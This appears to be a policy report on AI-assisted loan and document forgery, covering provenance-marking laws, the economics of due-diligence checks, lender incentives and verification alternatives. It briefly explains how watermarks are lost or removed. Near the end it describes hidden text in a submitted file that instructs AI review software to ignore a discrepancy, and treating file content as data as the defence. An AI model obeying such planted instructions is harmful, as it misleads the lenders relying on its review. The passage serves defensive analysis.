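California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, seven months later than first planned, and initially covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. An amendment, SB 1000, removed that threshold on 30 September with immediate effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The amendment also dropped a requirement to offer users a visible label.

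Providers must now put a hidden mark in every image, video and audio file that their systems create or alter, as far as technically feasible. The mark must give the provider's name, the system and its version, the time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove.

The act excludes minor changes such as cropping, sharpening and converting file formats. An applicant who uses an AI tool to sharpen a photo of a payslip therefore shouldn't end up with a marked document, while an applicant who uses one to change the salary should. But Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) points out that the act does not apply to AI-generated text, which leaves out forged emails and reference letters.

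#### China

China's rules came first, taking effect on 1 September 2025. They require providers to put a visible label on AI-made content that could mislead people and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Users can ask for a copy without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must then keep a log for at least six months. The rules also forbid people to remove or forge labels, but this is unlikely to deter someone who is already committing loan fraud.

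### How a forgery loses its mark

Like a digital signature, metadata doesn't survive a screenshot or a printout, but watermarks last longer. OpenAI uses both in images from ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and its API (the connection that other companies' software uses), partly because the watermark, Google's SynthID, can survive a screenshot. A forger may still be able to remove either one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) reports that the state senator who wrote the bill conceded that some marking methods can't yet withstand file compression, added noise or conversion to another format. Researchers have also removed invisible watermarks by adding noise to a picture and having a different model clean it up, though this might blur the small print on a bank statement.

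A forger can lose the mark without trying. After the image model changed a number in the crop, Wu and colleagues cut out just that field and pasted it into the original image. Any metadata stayed with the crop, which a forger has no reason to send to anyone. A watermark could survive only in the pasted field, which is probably too small for a detector to read, although the researchers didn't test this.

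#### PDF edits and text

An image watermark can't exist when an AI agent edits the text inside a PDF, because the agent never generates an image.

Text watermarks don't solve this. A model adds one by slightly favouring words that a secret rule selects, wherever several words would do. Suppose the rule favours half of all words, and a watermarked model uses them 70 percent of the time. A 200-word passage from that model would contain about 140 favoured words, while ordinary writing of the same length would contain about 100 and rarely more than 115. But when a forger changes $2,100 to $4,100, the forger has already chosen the only digit that changes, so the model has no choice in which to hide a pattern. The EU code reflects this limit. It requires watermarks only in free-form text of more than 200 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, according to the law firm Freshfields.

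A PDF can carry signed metadata. OpenAI lists PDFs among the files its checking tool can read, and Codex among the products it covers. But an agent usually edits a PDF by writing and running a short program. If the program runs on the forger's computer, the forger controls the finished file and can save it again without the metadata. The forger can also reuse the program to alter the next statement without using a model again.

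Longer texts are a better target for watermarking. An insurer could check client notes like those in the Minnesota billing frauds for a watermark. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic set out in August 2026 how it would mark Claude's text. A watermark would show that a model wrote the notes but not that they are false, because an honest care worker may also dictate a few facts to a chatbot and ask it to write them up.

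### Asking the provider about a file

A mark is useful to a lender only if the lender can read it. OpenAI's public tool accepts an image, an audio file or a PDF, checks it for C2PA metadata and a SynthID watermark, and reports which it found. Companies can also connect their own software to the tool. According to *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Reinisch, 2026), Meta has released a research demo that recognises images from its own AI.

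Each tool covers only its own company's products, so a lender has to send each document to several tools. California allows providers to rely on a shared tool from another company, which would help if enough of them chose the same one. It also requires every provider's tool to work with other software, so a lender could automate the checks.

OpenAI describes a positive result as a sign that one of its tools likely processed the content, which does not mean the content was forged.

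The invented lender described earlier has 950 honest applicants and 45 dishonest ones with passable forgeries. Suppose that 9 of the 45 forgeries still carry a mark, and that 1 percent of the honest applicants, about 10 people, used a chatbot to merge or shrink their files. The tools would flag 19 statements, about half of them forged. The other 36 forgeries would pass, making up 3.7 percent of the unflagged statements, compared with 4.5 percent of all statements before the check.

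That is a small gain, but the check costs almost nothing, and a lender can follow up a positive result by asking for the bank's original file. However, staff may mistake a negative result for a sign that the document is genuine. SB 1000's sponsor gave a similar reason for dropping visible labels, saying they can lead people to assume that unlabeled content is authentic.

Applicants also lose some privacy, because the lender sends their bank statements to AI companies they may never have dealt with. California bars providers from keeping or using personal information from these files beyond what is strictly necessary to comply with the act. A lender elsewhere would need similar terms in a contract.

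### Identity checks and logs

If a provider records which account produced each file, a mark can lead investigators to a forger. California's hidden mark already contains a unique identifier. Suppose a lender finds a forged payslip with a mark that still works. The police could ask the provider which account made it and what else that account made. This might reveal 50 more forged payslips at other lenders, even if the account holder had given a false name. The Decoder reported that OpenAI said in 2025 it had an internal tool for checking whether GPT-4o had made an image, but noted that it was unclear who used the tool and when.

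Providers could be required to verify their customers' identities, which would probably deter some casual forgers. China has required this of synthetic media services since 2023, for example through a phone number or identity card number. In 2025 OpenAI began asking some developers for a government identity document before they could use certain models through its API. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud computing companies verify the identities of their foreign customers, but the proposal was aimed at hacking and the training of large AI models, not forged documents.

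California has moved in the opposite direction. Under SB 1000 (text in CalMatters, 2026), a provider can't make access to its system depend on personal information beyond what it strictly needs to comply with the act, and nothing in the act requires it to know who its users are. Read literally, the clause would bar a provider from demanding a passport from someone who wants to generate a picture, though a court might read it more narrowly.

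That caution is reasonable, because a duty to identify users would cover everyone who asks a chatbot about an illness or a divorce, in order to catch a small number of forgers. A log detailed enough to trace a forged payslip also contains the genuine payslips that other people uploaded, so anyone who broke into it would get a large supply of real documents to copy.

Many identity checks rely on a picture of an identity document, and a forger can buy a fake one from a service like OnlyFake. The checks would do little to stop a serious forger, and the burden would fall mostly on honest users.

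Logs also expire. Lenders often discover a forgery only when the borrower stops paying, which may take years. If a provider deletes its logs after six months, the minimum in China's labelling rules, they will usually be gone before an investigation begins. Keeping them for five years would solve that problem but considerably increase the privacy risk.

### Effects on open models

A company that hosts its model can refuse requests, mark its output and keep logs. A developer who publishes a model for download can do little once people have it. The developer can add watermarking to the program that runs the model, but anyone can remove it. The EU code recommends building the watermark into the model itself, which makes it harder to remove, though users can often weaken it with further training.

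From 1 January 2027, California will bar sites that distribute such models from knowingly offering a system that doesn't meet the act's marking requirement, according to Morgan Lewis. This may keep unmarked models off the best-known sites, and so away from casual forgers. It won't affect copies that people already have or sites outside the state's reach.

These requirements also burden people with no connection to forgery. Since SB 1000 removed the million-user threshold, a student who puts a home-made image generator online has the same duties as Google and faces a penalty of $5,000 a day for each violation. Open models are also useful to people who check documents, such as the German researchers who had to keep their police data on the premises. A law that made it legally risky to publish open models would hinder such work, while forgers would keep using the copies they already had.

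### Making providers pay

The marking laws let governments fine a provider, but they don't compensate a lender who has lost money. California's act gives private parties no right to sue. The EU's new product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software, but it compensates only individuals, for harm such as injury, damaged property or destroyed data, so a bank that lends against a forged payslip gets nothing. In 2025 the European Commission gave up a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. A lender could still sue for negligence, but courts are often reluctant to make one company pay for a purely financial loss caused by someone else's crime.

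Supporters of full liability argue that providers profit from these tools and can best make them safer. But if 1 edit in 100,000 led to a loss of $6,000, the figure in the earlier invented loan example, liability would cost the provider an average of 6 cents per edit, about six times what the user pays. The provider would probably stop editing anything that looked like a financial document. Honest users would lose a useful tool, and forgers would switch to an open model whose developer may have no money to pay damages.

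It would also be hard to prove which model made a forgery. The best evidence would be the provider's own mark, so full liability would give providers a reason to make their marks easy to lose.

A narrower rule could make a provider liable only if it ignored a warning, for example if a lender reported a forgery carrying the provider's mark and the provider left the account open. California already has a similar rule for providers that license their models to other companies. The provider doesn't have to look for violations, but once it learns that an identifiable licensee has disabled the marking, it has 72 hours to end the licence or send the licensee a formal notice. If the licensee doesn't then fix the system or stop using it, the provider must report the licensee to the state's attorney general.

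## Costs, incentives and access in due diligence

Several of the frauds described earlier would probably have failed if someone had made one phone call. Lenders and investors sometimes skip such checks because they cost more than they save, or because the person who could make the check won't bear the loss.

### When a check is worth its price

A check is worth making when

p × s × L > C

A fraud check is worth making when it costs less than the average loss it prevents per application. Suppose 0.5 percent of a lender's applications are fraudulent, a check catches 80 percent of the frauds, and each one that gets through costs the lender $20,000. On average, the check saves 0.5% × 80% × $20,000 = $80 per application, so the lender should make it if it costs $25 but not if it costs $100.

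The check costs more than its fee. If the delay sends 2 percent of honest applicants to a faster lender, and each would have brought in $300 of profit, the check costs about $6 more per application. Staff also have to clear the false alarms. A second check is worth less than the first because it can catch only the frauds the first one missed. If it also catches 80 percent of those, it stops 16 percent of the original frauds and saves only $16.

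This arithmetic can justify skipping some checks on small loans, but rarely on large deals. Suppose an investor is about to put $10 million into a company, and a $50 call to its audit firm has a 50 percent chance of exposing a fraud that would cost the whole sum. The call is worth making if the chance of fraud is above 1 in 100,000. An investor who skips it may trust the founder completely, or worry about offending someone who has other offers.

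### Who feels the loss

The lender in the first example would pay up to $80 for the check because it could lose the full $20,000. Other people who could check the same loan have less at stake. The figures below are also invented.

| Who could make the check | Their loss if the fraud passes | Most the check is worth to them |
|---|---|---|
| A lender that keeps an unsecured loan | $20,000 | $80 |
| A lender that sells its loans and has to take back one bad loan in four | $5,000 on average | $20 |
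| A lender whose collateral covers 90 percent of the debt | $2,000 | $8 |
| A broker who earns $500 per loan and must return it if the loan fails | Nothing | $0 |

A broker who stops the application gives up the $500 commission, so a broker who doesn't check earns no less if the loan fails and $500 more if it never does. Brokers still risk their licences and reputations, but commission alone gives them no reason to check.

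When the lender sells the loan, most of the loss falls on the buyer, so the lender may skip a $25 check that would be worthwhile overall. Collateral, by contrast, reduces the loss itself. EY notes that rising property values protected Australian lenders from the cost of mortgage fraud for decades, and that this protection weakens when prices stop rising. Commonwealth Bank's suspect home loans had produced no bad debts when the press first examined them. But collateral doesn't protect the public when a borrower uses the house to launder money.

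#### Evidence from resold mortgages

*Securitization and Loan Performance* (2014) studied a large American mortgage bank and found that it screened loans less carefully when it was more likely to sell them, but that the loans it kept performed worse than the ones it sold. Both findings can be true because buyers may have been selective, for example by avoiding loans whose borrowers had already missed payments.

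Griffin and Maturana (2016), in *Who facilitated misreporting in securitized loans?*, looked for three kinds of misreporting in American loans that lenders had pooled and sold to investors: second mortgages missing from the records, owners who falsely claimed to live in the property, and inflated valuations. About 48 percent of the loans showed at least one. In two-thirds of the cases with an unreported second mortgage, the same lender had made both loans and could have found the problem in its own files, so the cost of checking can't explain those omissions. Misreporting was about as common among fully documented loans as among those with little documentation, though the three kinds did not include false income.

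Loan buyers can pass some of the loss back to the lender. According to FTI Consulting's *Mortgage Fraud*, loans based on falsified documents often default early, and the lender that made them may have to buy them back. The consultancy cites an average repurchase rate of 0.49 percent between April 2023 and October 2024. That rate covers repurchases for any reason, and a buyer is unlikely to re-examine the payslip behind a loan whose payments are up to date.

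Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two big US mortgage buyers, have become stricter about loans on apartment buildings. Multifamily Affordable Housing reports that Fannie Mae has investigated suspected fraud through outside lawyers and sometimes made the lenders pay for it. Since July 2025, Freddie Mac has been able to order lenders to investigate, including into their own past and present employees. This raises the cost of missed fraud for lenders, who are best placed to catch it.

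#### Pay and responsibility inside a bank

Pay can discourage checking even if the bank keeps the loan. In *Mortgage fraud*, an article for the law firm MinterEllison, Rigby and Shackell (2026) write that recent Australian cases have involved complicit accountants and brokers who earned referral commissions. They suggest that banks reconsider how much bankers' incentives reward compliance compared with sales.

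A bank may also have no one responsible for the whole problem. EY describes banks where the fraud team, the anti-money-laundering team and the team that oversees brokers each handle part of it, with separate systems and managers. One team may then have to pay for a check that mainly saves another team money.

### How lenders, brokers and regulators responded in 2026

Private credit firms, which lend investors' money outside the banking system, disagreed about whether the recent collapses called for any change. Nathan Hein of FTI Consulting told Alternative Credit Investor that some clients had carried on as usual because they considered the failures isolated. Others were adding at least some fraud checks to every new deal, such as tracing cash flows and dealings with related companies. Nearly all had reviewed their existing loans to some degree. Hein's firm sells such reviews, so his clients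 may be more worried than the average lender.

9fin, a financial news service, reports that a growing number of credit managers are hiring private investigators and ordering deeper background checks on borrowers' executives. The risk consultancy Kroll, which sells such checks, has seen more interest from clients. Checking two or three executives costs very little compared with a $50 million loan. But a background check can't expose someone committing fraud for the first time, and 9fin found that some investors in the failed companies had known about executives' histories and disregarded them.

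Lenders have also asked companies for more data. PYMNTS's *How Private Credit Is Turning Corporate Treasurers Into Data Vendors* (2026) describes lenders negotiating for access to detailed operating information, and argues that the quality of a company's information now affects whether it gets funding.

In Australia, The Adviser's *Open banking pitched as antidote to AI-fuelled loan fraud* describes research by the lending technology company NextGen, including a survey of 132 lending professionals. NextGen concluded that lenders were racing to replace manual document checks with bank feeds. Broking groups also told their members to verify facts at the source. Blake Buchanan of Specialist Finance Group said that "passing a document to a lender doesn't discharge that responsibility". Christa Malkin of AFG warned brokers against assuming that the lender's technology will catch everything. If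 a document looks wrong, she advises brokers to ask the client first, since there may be an innocent explanation, and to pause and escalate the application if doubts remain.

That advice gives the broker and the lender overlapping duties, which is useful only if both do the work. A second payment for the same bank feed adds almost nothing, and the check doesn't get done if each assumes the other has done it.

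#### Regulators and the argument over brokers

AUSTRAC has urged every Australian mortgage lender to search its existing loans for signs of fraud, report suspicious activity and strengthen its controls. In November its chief executive, Brendan Thomas, said the agency had "certainly" seen people use AI in the mortgage fraud it investigated earlier in the year (Tchetchenian, 2026, *ASIC says AI-fuelled fraud could have ‘chilling effect’ on consumers*). His statement is firmer evidence than the anonymous accounts of the Commonwealth Bank loans, but it doesn't show how much difference AI made.

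ASIC plans to review incentives in lending. The review should start between January and March 2027 and will probably cover changes that banks made in 2024 to their own lenders' bonuses, the use of referrers, and how lenders supervise brokers (Tchetchenian, 2026, *ASIC to review referrer programs, lender oversight of brokers*). The Mortgage & Finance Association of Australia, which represents brokers, welcomed the scrutiny of referrers and bankers' incentives but warned against adding rules for brokers, who already have a legal duty to act in the client's best interests (Martin, 2026, *ASIC targets referrers and banker incentives in lending review*). That duty may not do much to prevent forgery, because a client who wants a bigger loan may think a forged payslip is in their interests.

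The heads of ANZ and Westpac told parliament in November that brokers were a significant part of the fraud problem. Brokers disputed this, and one pointed out that customers who go straight to a bank commit fraud too. ANZ's chief executive, Nuno Matos, also said it was "not possible to say" in most cases whether the broker, the customer or someone else had faked the documents (Ell, 2026, *Major bank CEOs throw brokers under the bus for growing fraud problem*). A bank that can't establish who made a forgery will struggle to recover its loss from a broker.

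### What the law requires of those who rely on documents

Under the U.S. Code's *Minimum standards for residential mortgage loans*, American mortgage lenders must verify income by reviewing tax returns, payroll receipts, bank records or other third-party documents that provide "reasonably reliable evidence". The rule implementing the law (CFPB, 2013) uses a similar phrase. The agency's compliance guide, as quoted in an anonymous post on a compliance forum, allows lenders to get copies of payroll statements from the borrower if the records are reasonably reliable.

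A lender that accepts a convincing forged payslip has probably complied with the law. As forgery gets easier, a regulator or court might decide that a payslip supplied by the borrower is no longer reasonably reliable, but no court seems to have said so yet. The law's main purpose is to protect borrowers from loans they can't repay, and a borrower who forged a payslip would have a weak complaint against a lender that believed it.

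Auditors have a broader duty. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), which reproduces the IAASB's new fraud standard, requires them to seek high but not absolute assurance. An audit's limits do not excuse accepting "less than persuasive" evidence. If the company has a whistleblower programme, the auditor must now understand how it works. This seems sensible, since whistleblowers gave the first known warnings at Commonwealth Bank. But the IAASB declined to require a "suspicious mindset" because it wanted to keep ordinary audits distinct from forensic investigations.

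The FRC's *ISA (UK) 240*, the British version, applies from the same date in December 2026. Companies with calendar-year accounts will receive their first audit reports under the new standards in early 2028.

A private investor who sues for fraud may have to show that relying on the false document was reasonable. In DDJ Management v. Rhone Group (2010), New York's highest court let lenders pursue a claim over $40 million they had advanced on allegedly false accounts, partly because they had insisted on written assurances that the accounts were accurate. Such assurances cost almost nothing to request, but they are worth little if the company that gave them has already spent the money.

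#### Who pays when a forgery passes

The lender usually takes the first loss on a loan obtained with forged documents. It can sue the forger, but AUSTRAC warns that recovering money becomes much harder once it has moved. Someone who buys a company based on false accounts can claim against the seller. A private credit fund lends other people's money, so its investors bear most of any loss, though the manager may lose fees and future business.

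Hein told Alternative Credit Investor that a documented fraud programme is very helpful as a legal defence, and that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has signalled interest in some private credit firms. This gives managers a reason to run checks, but it rewards complete files more than effective checks. A manager who collects 200 documents from a borrower may learn less than one who makes five calls to its customers, yet look more diligent.

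### AI tools that read deal documents

Reviewing a company before buying it can involve thousands of contracts, accounts and legal papers. AI tools can summarise them, extract terms and analyse the figures, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Due Diligence Applications Need Rigorous Human Oversight* (2026). They should be particularly good at comparing every file with every other, which the underwriters in Ren and colleagues' study did badly.

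AI lowers the cost of a check, so more checks pass the break-even rule. If comparing a full set of documents by hand costs $100 and saves $80, the lender should skip it. If software does the same work for $2, the comparison is worthwhile even on a loan where it saves only $5.

The tools also make mistakes. In the article, the lawyer Jennifer Filippazzo warns that software may invent facts or miss a serious legal risk in an unusual contract. A buyer that relies on the tool's summary may discover after the sale that the seller overstated its results. Reviewers can reduce this risk by requiring the tool to cite the page for each figure and checking the figures that affect the price.

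Checking a summary against the source document doesn't help if the document is false. Software reading the alleged forgery in the GameOn case would have reported a balance of more than $13 million, and a careful lawyer would have found that number in the document. A summary can even make a forgery harder to notice, because it leaves out signs such as an odd font or missing bank metadata. Software should therefore also record where each document came from, so that readers can see which figures are supported only by documents the applicant supplied.

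Applicants can adapt to automated reviewers. *AI making private lending faster is making fraud easier, CEO warns* (Sexton, 2026) reports a lending executive's view that the tools that speed up lending also make it easier to fabricate the documents lenders rely on. *AI Fraudsters Are Building the Perfect Fake Borrower* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes machine-generated applicants designed to look ideal to automated credit models. A submitted file could also contain hidden text instructing the software to ignore a discrepancy. Lenders can defend against this by having the software treat everything in a file as data, not instructions, though current models don't always keep the two apart.

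AI may help more if it makes outside checks cheaper. Software could pick the 20 strangest-looking invoices, find each customer's contact details independently and draft letters asking the customers to confirm the invoices. The replies would come from the customers, so even a forger who controls every paper in the file wouldn't control them.

### Who loses from stricter proof

A salaried employee with one bank account can satisfy a strict lender in minutes. Self-employed people may have irregular income spread over several accounts, and their latest tax return may be more than a year old. Recent migrants may have years of savings in a foreign bank that offers no data feed and whose statement format the loan officer has never seen. People who are paid in cash may have no income record that anyone else can confirm. A small firm whose bookkeeper works one day a week may be unable to provide the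 detailed data that private credit lenders now want.

Detection software makes the problem worse when it wrongly flags documents unlike those in its training data. US law bars lenders from discriminating by national origin, so a lender that routinely rejects foreign documents may also face legal risk.

Whether a lender serves people without digital records depends partly on the cost of checking them another way. Suppose 100 of them apply and 90 are honest. An honest borrower brings in $300 of profit, and a dishonest one costs $6,000. An interview stops 8 of the 10 dishonest applicants but also turns away 5 honest ones.

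| What the lender does | Result |
|---|---|
| Approves all 100 | $33,000 loss |
| Refuses all 100 | $0 |
| Interviews everyone at $100 each | $3,500 profit |
| Interviews everyone at $150 each | $1,500 loss |

At $150 per interview, a profit-seeking lender would refuse all 100 people, 90 of whom are honest. It could raise its interest rate instead, but that would drive away honest borrowers first, because people who never intend to repay don't care about the rate.

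Governments can lower the cost of verification. Australian lending groups have asked the Treasurer to let lenders read tax-office income data with the applicant's consent, according to PYMNTS. Malkin told Martin that this would be particularly useful for the self-employed. It would not help people whose income was never reported to the tax office or who only recently arrived in the country.

### Fallbacks when records are missing

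A lender that offers an easier route to people without records has to stop people who have records from using it. Low-documentation mortgages in the United States were meant mainly for the self-employed, but during the housing boom they also attracted salaried borrowers who could have proved their income but chose not to. A lender can require a data feed from anyone who works for a large employer, and reserve interviews and visits for applicants who explain why they have no such records.

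In an interview, a self-employed plumber can explain which suppliers she uses, how she prices a job and why January was slow. Someone with an invented business may struggle to do this. In a remote interview, though, an AI assistant could supply the answers, so it is safer to talk at the workplace. Interviewers also have biases and may mistake nervousness or poor English for dishonesty. Written questions and a second opinion before any refusal would reduce that risk.

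A site visit can show whether a business has the office, staff and stock it claims. An expert quoted by Alternative Credit Investor said such checks would be most likely to expose problems on the riskiest loans. A visit may cost several hundred dollars, which is trivial for a large loan but too much to justify for a $5,000 one.

**Staged funding.** A lender can pay out $20,000 in four parts of $5,000, each after the borrower has made some payments or shown what the last part bought. A borrower who plans to disappear then gets $5,000 instead of $20,000. Under the break-even rule, a check worth $80 on the full loan is worth $20 on the first part, so the lender can accept someone whose papers it can't fully verify with less risk. Staging suits business loans and building projects, but not home purchases, which need the full amount at once. A patient fraudster may also repay the first part in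 order to get the rest.

EY advises boards to treat lending fraud as a risk throughout the life of the loan, not just at approval. *Banks urged to work closer with broker channel to stamp out fraud* (Tchetchenian, 2026) reports a warning from Corporate Recovery Partners, an Australian debt recovery firm, which says it saw more than a dozen secured loans this year default almost as soon as the lender paid out, after which the borrowing companies went into liquidation. Monitoring can help the lender stop the next payment and identify other loans to examine, though it can't recover money that has already gone.

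Rigby and Shackell recommend looking for missed payments that cluster around one broker, postcode or employer, starting with loans that had fast-track approval. This should work best on unsecured loans, where fraudsters tend to take the money and vanish. It is less useful against money launderers, who tend to repay on time, so on property loans the lender also has to check whose account the repayments come from.
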